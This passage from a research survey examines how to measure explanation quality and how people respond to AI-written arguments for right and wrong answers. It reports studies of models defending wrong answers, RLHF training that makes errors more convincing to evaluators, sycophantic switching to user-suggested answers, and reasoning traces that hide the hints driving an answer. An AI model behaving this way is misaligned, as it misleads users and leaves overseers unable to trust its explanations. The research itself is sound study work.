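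Jiang and colleagues tested the measures on StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions that take several steps to answer. When the question is whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse, the human rationale lists three facts: he is a person, horses are bigger than people, and people can ride horses. The researchers compared such facts with three kinds of leaking rationale. Scores are comparable only within a row.

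| Measure | Facts | Facts plus the answer | Restatement | Bare answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RORA | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.043 | 0.038 |
| REV | −0.038 | 0.145 | −0.005 | 0.147 |
| LAS | 0.024 | undefined | 0.131 | undefined |

Only RORA scores the facts well above the restatement and the bare answer, and adding the answer to the facts barely changes the RORA score. LAS is undefined in two columns because every rationale there leaks the answer, so the non-leaking group is empty. REV did much better on ECQA, where the restatement doesn't determine the answer.

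RORA's scores for individual rationales also correlated better with human judgments than REV's did (0.36 versus 0.05). But RORA doesn't check whether a rationale's facts are true, and it needs tuning, because too strong a penalty makes the evaluator ignore the reasoning as well as the leaks. It also doesn't detect whether a model wrote a rationale to justify an answer it was given. When Jiang and colleagues gave GPT-4 each question and its answer, the resulting rationales scored 0.283, more than twice the score of the human-written facts.

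### Testing the measures themselves

Chan, Nie and colleagues (2022), in *FRAME*, proposed three axioms for measures based on simulatability:

- The bare answer should score higher than any other rationale.
- The score should change when the rationale's meaning changes, but not when only its wording does.
- The bare answer's score shouldn't depend on how good the model is at the task.

None of the existing measures satisfied all three requirements. The one closest to Hase and colleagues' method did badly on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Giving the reader the model's answer improved the reader's predictions by only 9.1 points, and changing the meaning of that answer moved the score by only 5.2 points. The bare answer's score also differed by 33 points between questions the model had got right and those it had got wrong.

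Chan and colleagues blamed the reader's pretraining, which lets it guess many answers without the rationale. A reader trained from scratch did far better, with figures of 54.8, 40.8 and 1.9 points. But it did worse on the three-option commonsense questions, where changing the answer's meaning moved its score by 26 points, compared with 83 for a pretrained reader that had learned to predict the right answers.

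They also tried this with people. To block prior knowledge, they shifted every letter one place along the alphabet, so "hello" became "ifmmp". Five people worked through 50 questions, and the gain from seeing the bare answer rose from 52 points with ordinary text to 72 with the cipher.

The first axiom contradicts REV and RORA, which are both meant to give a bare answer almost no credit. The axiom makes sense as a check on the reader, because a reader that barely responds to the answer itself is unlikely to respond to subtler support, but it would be an absurd definition of a good rationale. Chan and colleagues accept that a bare answer conveys very little about reasoning, and they conclude that the field should move beyond measures of this kind.

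### Adding the strongest rival

REV and RORA measure how much a rationale helps one answer, but not how much it helps the others. This hardly matters on a true-or-false question, because whatever one answer gains, the other loses. With three or more answers, a rationale can help its own answer and the strongest rival equally. Simulatability and LAS take rivals into account, but crudely, because they record only which answer the reader ranks first, not how far ahead it is.

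The remedy is to apply the same formula to the strongest rival answer and subtract the result. With RORA, this gives the odds form of the fixed-rationale measure, with an evaluator that ignores leaks as the reader. This calculation needs no further training if the evaluator already gives a probability for every answer. REV would also need a restatement of the rival answer, such as "When the crew throws the iron overboard, the water level stays the same."

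The table also includes the earlier rationale, which shows only that the level can't rise. That rationale raises the probability of a falling level to 37.5% without changing its odds against a steady one. The informative rationale lowers the probability of a steady level to 15%.

| Rationale for "falls" (invented scores) | Simulatability gain | RORA | RORA minus the rival's score |
|---|---|---|---|
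| Empty | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leaking | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Rules out only a rise | 0 | 0.22 | 0 |
| Informative | 1 | 0.98 | 2.18 |

RORA gives a rationale some credit for ruling out a rise, and subtracting the rival answer's score removes that credit. The subtraction also more than doubles the informative rationale's score, because that rationale is evidence against a steady level as well as for a falling one.

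### What researchers use in 2026

Simulatability is still in use, often with a different question for the reader. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ask the reader to predict what the model will answer to a *related* question. A model might judge whether a patient has heart disease and explain why. The reader sees that case and the model's answer, then predicts the model's answer for a patient who differs in one or two respects, with and without the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieves:

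> normalized simulatability gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if an explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, the score is 30%. Restating the answer doesn't raise accuracy, because the reader already knows it. In the lock example, the related question could replace the iron with timber, which floats. "The water level falls" wouldn't help the reader predict the model's new answer, but the argument about weight and volume would.

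Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, explanations scored between 11% and 36.5%. Some were badly misleading. For example, GPT-5.2 chose not to swerve a vehicle away from four men and into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the sexes were swapped. Depending on the model, about 6% to 15% of explanations left all five reader models with the wrong prediction.

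Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. Scores fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. The researchers take this drop as evidence that models have information about themselves that outsiders lack. But the replacement explanations kept roughly nine tenths of the score, so any capable writer who knows the question and the answer could achieve most of it.

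In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) also have a reader predict answers to altered questions before and after seeing an explanation. Their *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) makes the before-and-after comparison with both human users and model judges. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) follows Hase and colleagues more closely by training a separate reader for each type of explanation, but it covers only explanations that point to features of the input.

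Leakage remains a problem. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) showed readers a text classifier's past decisions with explanations, then had them predict its decisions on new texts. The readers mostly seemed to classify the texts themselves. The classifier had got half the test cases wrong, so a reader who always gave the right answer would score 50%. Yet readers who saw only the task and the category names scored above 70% on several datasets, which means they shared at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes.

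Explanations added little to this, and their content sometimes made no difference. In an occupation task, one method associated "dentist" with "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth" and another gave "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor", which counted against "dentist", yet readers scored 71.2% with either method.

Poché and colleagues then hid the category names behind labels such as "Class_1", so that readers would have to use the explanations. A dummy method that explained each decision by naming the category did best. They recommend including such a dummy in every comparison, along with difficult tasks and many cases that the classifier got wrong. Their readers were fairly small models that didn't reason before answering, so stronger models might make better use of explanations.

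### Long reasoning traces

A long reasoning trace usually states its answer before it ends, so a reader given the whole trace can copy the answer. In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters by cutting traces into ten parts and giving weaker models progressively more of each trace. On their own, the weaker models solved between 16% and 46% of problems from AIME, a mathematics contest. With complete traces from stronger models, their accuracy was on average within 0.2 percentage points of the stronger models'.

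Much of this was copying. When the readers had to answer immediately, 94.5% of their first correct answers on AIME came only after the trace had stated the answer. When they could continue reasoning from a partial trace, 88% of their first correct answers came before that point, so the earlier steps contained useful reasoning.

The pattern depended on the task. On MMLU-Pro, which has multiple-choice knowledge questions, 64% of first correct answers came before the trace had stated the answer, even when readers had to answer immediately. Cheng and colleagues attribute this partly to what the readers already knew. On logic puzzles with multi-part answers, readers who had to answer immediately had seen an average of 83% of the parts by the time they first got the whole answer right.

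The older measures don't transfer easily to such traces. LAS is undefined if every trace leaks. RORA detects words that give answers away across a whole dataset, which works better for "True" and "False" than for contest answers, where the number changes with each problem. Mayne and colleagues avoided the problem by asking about related questions, and they reached the same overall conclusion with reasoning traces as with short explanations.

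For the original question, an examiner could cut the trace before it first states its answer and compare the reader's odds with and without the remaining text. The cut sometimes has to come very early. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that showing a model the answer before it writes raises the share of traces that state the answer in their first fifth by 20.8 percentage points.

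The examiner would also need traces that lead to wrong answers. Cheng and colleagues counted first correct answers only where the stronger model was right, so their figures can't show whether a partial trace leading to a wrong answer would have convinced readers just as well.

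## How readers respond to arguments for right and wrong answers

To find out how convincing a rationale for a wrong answer can be, researchers usually choose a wrong answer, tell a model to defend it, and ask people what they think of the argument.

### Arguments for wrong answers only

In *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024) tested how readers respond to arguments for wrong answers, using 500 commonsense questions. For each question, they picked a "second-best" answer, only slightly worse than the official one, and told several models to convince an audience that it was definitely correct. Three crowd workers per question rated how convincing the answer was before and after reading the argument, choosing 1, 3 or 5.

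GPT-4's arguments raised the average rating from 2.96 to 3.53. Arguments from Claude and GPT-3.5 Turbo raised it much less, from 3.66 to 3.72 and from 3.74 to 3.84. All three increases were statistically significant. However, the first ratings shouldn't depend on which model wrote the argument, because the workers gave them before reading any argument. The workers who read GPT-4's arguments seem to have been more skeptical to begin with, which left more room for an increase, and they still gave the lowest final rating of the three groups.

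Ajwani and colleagues then had a newer version of GPT-4 look for ten persuasive techniques. In the commonsense arguments, the most common was playing up the answer's advantages over its rivals, which appeared in 79% to 90% of arguments, depending on the model. That figure means little, because the prompt required a sentence on why each rival was wrong. The next most common were selecting favorable evidence (67% to 79%) and selecting favorable facts (67% to 72%).

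In a second task, about whether one sentence follows from another, more than 90% of the arguments reframed the question. In one example, the first sentence describes two boys in shorts and sandals throwing pebbles from a dirt path into a body of water. The second, that two boys are throwing pebbles into a body of water, plainly follows. The researchers told GPT-4 to defend the answer "neutral", meaning that the first sentence neither implies the second nor rules it out. GPT-4 argued that the second sentence was accurate but not a comprehensive summary of the first. That is true, but the task was not about whether the summary was comprehensive. The argument that nothing has flowed in or out of the lock has the same flaw. The crowd workers also found few factual errors in GPT-4's commonsense arguments, rating their accuracy 4.68 out of 5.

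Ajwani and colleagues didn't collect ratings of arguments for the right answers, so their data provide only half of what's needed to calculate a likelihood ratio. They expected models to use the same techniques when defending right answers, but they didn't check.

### Adding arguments for the right answers

For *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) took 100 commonsense questions, half about social situations and half about general knowledge, and kept the right answer and one wrong answer to each. GPT-4o wrote one argument for and one against each answer. For a question about where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private, the right answer was "bedroom". GPT-4o argued for it on the grounds that a bedroom is private and quiet, and against it on the grounds that in many households the bedroom is a communal space.

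People saw one answer at a time, with the argument for it, the argument against it, or both, and rated its plausibility from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). Five people rated each combination, for a total of 3,000 ratings. The ratings without any argument came from an earlier study of the same questions. The top row of the table is calculated from the changes Palta and colleagues report.

| Argument shown | Social: right | Social: wrong | Gap | General: right | General: wrong | Gap |
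|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.11 | 2.34 | 1.77 | 4.35 | 2.41 | 1.94 |
| For the answer | 3.84 | 2.81 | 1.03 | 3.91 | 2.86 | 1.05 |
| Against the answer | 2.72 | 1.85 | 0.87 | 3.28 | 1.96 | 1.32 |
| Both | 3.36 | 2.39 | 0.97 | 3.70 | 2.24 | 1.46 |

A supporting argument raised people's ratings of wrong answers by about 0.46 points but lowered their ratings of right answers, by 0.26 points on the social questions and 0.44 on the others. So when every answer came with an argument in its favor, the gap between right and wrong answers shrank by more than 40%. People still rated right answers about a point higher, compared with almost two points higher when there were no arguments. Since the arguments narrowed the gap, what remained of it probably came from what people already knew.

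Palta and colleagues suggest an explanation for why an argument for a right answer would make it seem less likely. They draw on the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that speakers should give as much information as the conversation needs and no more. If someone bothers to argue that an obvious answer is plausible, a listener may conclude that it is *at most* plausible.

The ratings without arguments came from different people in an earlier study. If the new raters avoided the ends of the scale, ratings would have fallen for right answers and risen for wrong ones without any persuasion. This can't fully explain the change, because the new raters gave wrong answers very low ratings when they saw an argument against them. Within the new study, a wrong answer to a social question averaged 2.81 with an argument for it and 1.85 with an argument against it, a difference that must be due to the arguments.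 How much the arguments narrowed the gap between right and wrong answers is less certain, since that depends on the older ratings.

Palta and colleagues also collected 13,600 ratings from 17 language models. Supporting arguments raised the models' ratings of both right and wrong answers, but raised those of wrong answers more. On the social questions, the gap between right and wrong answers fell from 1.73 to 1.11 for OpenAI's models and from 1.08 to 0.68 for the other models, so replacing human readers with models doesn't avoid the problem.

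### Readers who don't know the answer

People need little help with common-sense questions, so an argument can hardly improve their judgment and can easily worsen it. But people who ask a chatbot a question usually don't know the answer.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, studied how 308 people responded to arguments for right and wrong answers. They chose 12 trivia questions with two possible answers. Fewer than half of a pilot group had answered each one correctly. They then ran a swapped-answer test by asking ChatGPT why the right answer was correct and, separately, why the wrong answer was correct. Participants were shown ChatGPT's explanations as responses from a fictional AI called Theta.

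Participants rated how well each response justified its answer on a scale from 1 to 7. The average rating was 5.52 for explanations of right answers and 5.51 for explanations of wrong ones, so readers could not have used how good a justification seemed to tell which answers were right.

Kim and colleagues also recorded how often participants gave the same answer as Theta. Some of Theta's responses included three clickable sources, with or without an explanation. The last column divides how often participants agreed with right answers by how often they agreed with wrong ones, which is the likelihood ratio of their agreement.

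| Shown with the answer | Agreed when right | Agreed when wrong | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 0.86 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 0.94 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 1.08 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 1.04 |

The first ratio is below 1 because the researchers picked questions on which intuition misleads people. Adding an explanation increased agreement with both right and wrong answers, which is the paper's main warning. The increase was larger for right answers (11 points versus 4.6), so participants' accuracy, averaged over right and wrong answers, rose slightly from 44.5% to 47.7%. However, agreement with wrong answers had less room to rise, and Kim and colleagues don't report a significant difference between the two increases.

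Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, while none of the explanations for right answers did. These contradictions could have alerted readers to the errors. For example, Theta answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which makes the share roughly half. Participants agreed with wrong answers less often when the explanation was inconsistent, but they still agreed 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent.

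Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, separated the effect of an AI's explanation from the effect of its answer alone. In their experiment, 589 people each rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), then saw an AI's verdict and could revise their rating. Some participants got only the verdict, and others also got an explanation by GPT-3, an early language model.

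A wrong verdict without an explanation raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation increased these shifts by 0.32 and 0.72 points, a little over 40% in each case. People also believed a false headline more when the stated reasons implied that it was true than when they didn't.

The paper's title refers to another result, that "deceptive" explanations changed beliefs more than honest ones. Danry and colleagues compared the size of the changes, and an honest explanation can't move somebody who already believes a true headline much further, whereas a deceptive one can move them most of the way down the scale. The result therefore doesn't show that GPT-3 argued better for falsehoods. The researchers also generated several explanations for each headline and kept the ones that scored best on relevance and lack of repetition, so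 a typical explanation might have been less persuasive.

### Explanations that argue both sides

If one-sided arguments persuade people of wrong answers, one possible remedy is to show the case against the answer as well. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, compared this with the kinds of explanation that chatbots usually provide. They gave high school graduates problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, which the participants could follow but mostly couldn't solve. Each participant judged four right and four wrong answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 and earned a bonus for each correct judgment.

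Five groups of 25 people took part. One group saw only the answer. Each of the other groups also saw R1's full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it. A model other than R1 wrote the arguments afterwards.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Likelihood ratio | Accuracy | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
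| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 1.11 | 53.8% | 47.3% |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 1.28 | 58.3% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 1.44 | 60.4% | 40.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 1.29 | 56.2% | 43.6% |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 1.39 | 60.4% | 41.9% |

"False trust" is the share of accepted answers that were wrong, so it depends on the model's accuracy as well as the reader's judgment. If R1 had been right 90% of the time and readers' acceptance rates for right and wrong answers had not changed, false trust in the two-sided group would have been 7% instead of 41%. The likelihood ratio doesn't have this problem because it uses only those two acceptance rates.

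Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided explanation improves people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't support "only", because readers of full traces were just as accurate, at 60.4%. The researchers add that only the two-sided group accepted more right answers and rejected more wrong ones than the group that saw just the answer, but readers of summaries also did both, and readers of traces did both by a very small margin. They also write that traces and one-sided arguments increased false trust, although the group with no explanation had the highest false trust.

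People who read the two-sided explanation accepted fewer wrong answers than people who read the trace, but also fewer right ones. That is preferable if accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one, as it might in medicine. But a rejection was stronger evidence that the answer was wrong when it came from someone who had read the trace. Those readers rejected 25% of right answers and 46% of wrong ones, a ratio of 0.54, compared with 0.61 in the two-sided group.

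All these differences could be chance. Each group made only about 100 judgments of wrong answers, and the drop from 54.2% to 46.9% is about as large as its standard error. If we treat every judgment as independent, a rough 95% interval for the likelihood ratio is 1.1 to 1.9 for two-sided explanations, 1.1 to 1.7 for traces and 0.9 to 1.4 for the bare answer. The true intervals are wider because each person made eight judgments, so they aren't independent. Even if the ratio of 1.44 is accurate, it raises a reader's confidence only from 50% to 59%.

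Palta and colleagues found that adding the argument against an answer to the argument for it widened the gap between right and wrong answers on general knowledge questions, from 1.05 to 1.46, but not on social questions. For both kinds of question, the gap was still much smaller than when readers saw no argument. Counterarguments may undo some of the harm of a one-sided argument without making people better judges than they were with no argument.

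Palod and colleagues also asked whether each explanation helped participants understand how the AI had reached its answer. Participants said yes for 83% of the one-sided arguments, which a different model had written after the fact, but for only 56.5% of the traces, which R1 had written before answering. They accepted 86.7% of the answers whose traces they found helpful and 35.6% of the rest, but they judged the rest more accurately (66.7% correct, compared with 55.8%). This fits the earlier point that the lack of a convincing rationale can be evidence against an answer.

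### Explanations that a reader can check

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves someone's decisions only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer, which would explain why explanations so often fail to help. Their standard for success is *complementary performance*, in which a person and an AI together do better than either would alone.

Their main example is a maze that an AI claims has a way through. Without an explanation, the user must either trust the AI or solve the maze. If the AI draws the route, the user can follow it to see whether it crosses a wall. Many hard problems in computer science likewise take very long to solve but have solutions that are quick to check.

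A route that crosses no walls can exist only if the maze has a way through. If the AI's "yes" is wrong, the probability that it can give such a route is zero, however persuasive it is, so a reader who checks the route carefully can be certain that the "yes" is right. Fok and Weld point out that the check works in only one direction, because a faulty route doesn't show that there is no good one.

Most explanations that researchers have tested don't help people check whether the system's answer is right. For example, a system that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend might list the factors that most influenced its prediction. Even if the list is accurate, nobody can use it to check whether the defendant will reoffend. Fok and Weld therefore consider faithfulness largely irrelevant to this kind of decision, though they accept that it may matter when debugging the system.

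Fok and Weld support the argument with a table of 29 experimental tasks from earlier studies. All five tasks in which the explanations let people verify the answer showed complementary performance. Only three of the other 24 did, and in those three, people did just as well when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. However, Fok and Weld classified the tasks themselves after the results were known, and some cases needed judgment. For example, they count rationales for questions about long documents as uncheckable in one study and as checkable in another, where the rationales were interactive.

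Kim and colleagues' later results on sources are a fairer test and mostly fit. Sources give readers a way to check an answer, and they were the only addition that raised agreement with right answers while lowering agreement with wrong ones. Participants who clicked on a source were right 60.1% of the time, against 49.2% for those who had sources but didn't click, though this may be because more careful people click more. Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked. A persuasive explanation can also undo much of the benefit of sources. When an explanation accompanied them, agreement with wrong answers went back up from 68.2% to 76.9%.

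### Training models to win approval

In the experiments so far, researchers told a model which answer to defend. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked whether ordinary training could make a model's own wrong answers more convincing. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a model to produce responses that people rate highly. Because human ratings are expensive, the scores usually come from a second model, the *reward model*, which is trained to imitate those ratings.

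Wen and colleagues trained one model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write computer programs. For the first, they tried two reward models, one that imitated judgments of similar arguments and one that imitated general chatbot preferences. The second earned its reward by passing two simple tests, which resembled how people checked the code. Human evaluators then had three minutes to judge an answer or ten minutes to judge a program.

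The table shows the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted. The last two columns show the highest possible likelihood ratio for their acceptance, assuming they accepted every right output.

| Training | Wrong outputs accepted before | After | Highest possible ratio before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| Questions, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% | 2.1 | 1.4 |
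| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% | 3.4 | 2.1 |

Wen and colleagues' training hardly improved accuracy, but evaluators approved of the models' answers more often. Before training, the question-answering model's errors were often easy to spot, for instance when it started by defending answer A and ended up defending B. After training, its invented evidence was more believable, and its arguments for wrong answers contained fewer contradictions, the only clue that helped participants in Kim and colleagues' study. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled evaluators far less often.

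Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute that this was ordinary training. They found that the code cut the passages so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable from what remained. The reward model never received the passage. Training could therefore only make answers sound right, since the model couldn't learn to give correct answers and the reward model couldn't have recognized them.

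Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the general reward model, using full passages, a newer base model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original it had stayed near 50%. When they cut the passages again, accuracy barely rose above chance, so access to the full passages accounted for most of the improvement. They didn't rerun the other question-answering version or the programming task, where cuts affected about a third of the problems.

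*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a version of the same critique, was published with a reply from the original researchers. They note that training software commonly cuts long inputs, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long document. Their worry about such readers is realistic, but their paper had presented the setup as standard practice without mentioning either restriction.

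The critique weakens the general claim about RLHF more than it weakens the measurements. Evaluators did accept 65% to 70% of the trained model's wrong answers, and the model is an example of one of Wang's weaker rationalizers, a generator tuned to win its judges' approval. But Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human evaluation, so their rerun can't show whether people could more easily reject the corrected model's remaining wrong answers.

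## Rationales written to fit an answer the user suggested

In most of the persuasion experiments, researchers picked an answer and told a model to argue for it. But a model may also defend a wrong answer without being told to, just because the user seems to favor it. This tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy is called *sycophancy*, and researchers can use it to run a swapped-answer test that is closer to everyday use.

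Researchers ask a question plainly, then ask it again while suggesting a wrong answer, and compare the model's answers and reasons. Asked plainly about the boat in the lock, a model might say that the level falls and give an explanation based on weight and volume. If the user adds "I think it stays the same", the model might agree and explain that nothing has flowed in or out. The problem is the same in both conversations, so it can't explain why the answer changed, and the model can evidently write a rationale for either answer.

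This doesn't show that the second rationale is as good as the first. To test that, someone would have to score both without knowing which answer is right, and the studies below didn't do this. They mostly recorded whether the answer changed and whether the rationale mentioned the suggestion.

### Planted biases

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) established this design in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 questions from 13 kinds of reasoning task and had them reason before answering. In one version, the user said which answer they thought was right. In another, the prompt began with worked examples whose correct answer was always (A). When these cues pointed to wrong answers, accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points.

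In one question, the model had to judge whether the sentence "Wayne Rooney shot from outside the eighteen" was plausible. Without a bias, it wrote that Rooney is a soccer player and that shooting from outside the 18-yard box is part of soccer, so the sentence was plausible. When every worked example had the answer (A), which here meant "implausible", it again wrote that Rooney is a soccer player, but added that the phrase isn't common in soccer and that "eighteen" probably refers to a yard line in American football or golf. A reader who knows little about soccer could easily accept either version.

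Turpin and colleagues read 426 explanations for answers that followed the bias. The model mentioned the bias in only one of them. In the other 425, it argued for the answer as though it had reached it on its merits.

### Whether reasoning models mention the hint

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on models trained to write long reasoning traces. They added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions and examined the cases where a hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

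In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) extended the test to 12 open-weight models and 498 questions. All the hints pointed to wrong answers. Young counted a hint as influential if the model gave the suggested answer with the hint and a different answer without it. This happened 10,276 times with the five hints that added text to the question.

Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the traces acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, almost twice the earlier figure, possibly because Young's hints were more explicit and the judging criteria were broader.

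The rates also depended on the hint and on how Young counted acknowledgments. In one method, Claude judged whether the trace relied on the hint to reach its answer. A second method searched for phrases such as "the professor believes" and passed only the remaining traces to a panel of models.

| Hint pointing to the wrong answer | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Acknowledged, phrase search first |
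|---|---|---|
| "You" gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A tag in the question lists it as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone found it by breaking into the answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two methods differ most on the professor's opinion. Nearly all the traces mentioned the professor, but Claude classified only about half as relying on the opinion. A model can mention the professor's opinion and then argue for the same answer as if it had worked it out independently. Whether such a trace acknowledges the hint depends partly on how acknowledgment is defined.

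Readers who see only the final response learn much less. In a rougher keyword count, about 87.5% of traces mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of final responses did. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its traces but in none of its final responses.

### The sentence where a model gives in

Duszenko (2026), in *Sycophantic Anchors*, looked for the point in a trace at which the model commits to the user's answer. The tests were short conversations in which a user shared some worry or personal stake, asked a school science question and suggested a wrong answer. Duszenko used only questions that the model usually got right without the conversation, and located the commitment by resampling:

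1. Cut the trace just before a sentence and let the model finish it 20 times.
2. Cut the trace just after that sentence and let the model finish it another 20 times.
3. Subtract the second share of right answers from the first.

If 16 of 20 completions are right without the sentence and 4 of 20 are right with it, the sentence has lowered accuracy by 60 percentage points. Duszenko calls a sentence a *sycophantic anchor* if it lowers accuracy by at least 50 percentage points.

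In one conversation, the user said that a tsunami had destroyed their grandmother's village, then asked which geological events are most common at the boundaries of tectonic plates and suggested tidal waves and sedimentation. The model was leaning toward the right answer, earthquakes and volcanoes. Then it wrote that, given the village's destruction and because plate boundaries under the ocean cause tsunamis, it now leaned toward the user's answer. Duszenko measured the model's probabilities for the answers after each sentence. The odds of the right answer over the user's were about 220 to 1 before the model wrote that sentence and about 1 to 11 after it (assuming natural logarithms).

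The model's reason fails the fixed-rationale test. Plate boundaries cause tsunamis mostly through underwater earthquakes, as the model wrote two sentences later, so its reason supports "earthquakes and volcanoes" at least as well as it supports tidal waves.

Claude Opus 4.5 sorted 1,462 anchors from one small model into six categories. It classed 606 (41%) as "false rationalization", which is reasoning that sounds plausible but is incorrect. In another 22%, the small model deferred to the user's suggestion, and in 18% it expressed uncertainty but still settled on the wrong answer.

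The 41% is a rough estimate of the share of sentences, not of wrong answers. Claude classified each sentence without the question, so it often lacked the information to identify incorrect reasoning. One example of false rationalization is the claim that bacteria are everywhere, from the deepest parts of the ocean to hot springs, which is more or less true. The number of anchors is also puzzling. Only 101 of the 509 conversations ended with the model agreeing with the user, and the traces that contained any anchors must have averaged at least ten each. Accuracy can't fall by 50 points ten times in one trace unless it keeps recovering between drops.

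### Less agreement, but better disguised

In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether reasoning makes models more or less sycophantic. They gave six models about 3,100 questions with known answers, with and without an instruction to reason step by step. They then suggested a wrong answer in the prompt, either as the user's own view or as a Stanford professor's. The table shows how often models switched to the suggested answer on questions they had first answered correctly.

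| Model | User's view: no reasoning | User's view: reasoning | Professor's view: no reasoning | Professor's view: reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.1% | 17.2% | 16.0% | 25.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 21.9% | 14.5% | 50.4% | 23.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 32.1% | 23.9% | 77.3% | 44.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.5% | 25.1% | 50.7% | 18.4% |
| o3-mini | 5.5% | 1.3% | 21.8% | 11.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 38.3% | 8.2% | 83.9% | 20.7% |

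Reasoning lowered the rate for five of the six models, often by half or more, but raised it for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When a model gave in after reasoning, the user received both the wrong answer and a rationale for it.

Feng and colleagues then looked at how those rationales reached the suggested answer. On questions with known answers, the most common pattern was inconsistency, in which the trace supported another answer or none and then abruptly concluded with the suggested one. Less often, the model miscalculated or made up facts. On subjective questions, such as everyday moral dilemmas, models mostly listed the advantages of the suggested option and ignored its drawbacks. A one-sided argument may be harder for a reader to catch than an abrupt change of conclusion, because it may contain no false step.

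Models sometimes make similar abrupt changes when researchers assign the wrong answer. *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026) asked models to reproduce the reasoning behind students' errors. One model correctly calculated 18, then changed the calculation for no good reason to get the required 36. A reader who can follow the arithmetic would score that rationale below an honest solution, so it would count in the model's favor in a swapped-answer test.

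A trace that doesn't mention the suggestion isn't proof that the model followed it. Feng and colleagues also examined cases in which a model gave in to the suggestion when it answered without reasoning but resisted when it reasoned. In those cases, the trace most often didn't mention the suggestion at all.

In other cases, a model changes its answer without changing its reasoning. In *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) challenged models' answers up to eight times without giving them any new evidence. On two sets of multiple-choice questions, when Qwen3-32B first switched from a right answer to a wrong one, it still reached the right answer in its trace about half the time. For example, when a user asked "Are you sure?" about where tonsillar tissue is found, the model again concluded in its trace that the answer was C, but answered D. A reader who can see such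 a trace has clear evidence against the answer.

Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026), in *Talked Out of the Truth*, found much less of this mismatch in five recent models answering questions about images. The reasoning and the answer usually shifted to the user's claim together. To test whether the reasoning was driving the answer, they took questions on which models had adopted the user's claim under every kind of pressure tested. They replaced the model's reasoning with its own correct reasoning from before the pressure, left the user's claim in place, and asked for a final answer.

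This recovered 79.2% of the answers on mathematics problems but only 31.4% on yes-or-no questions about pathology images. The models may have copied answers from the restored reasoning, a problem Cheng and colleagues had found with complete traces. Even so, the low figure for pathology suggests that the user's claim can often override correct reasoning in the text.

### Suggestions that come with reasons

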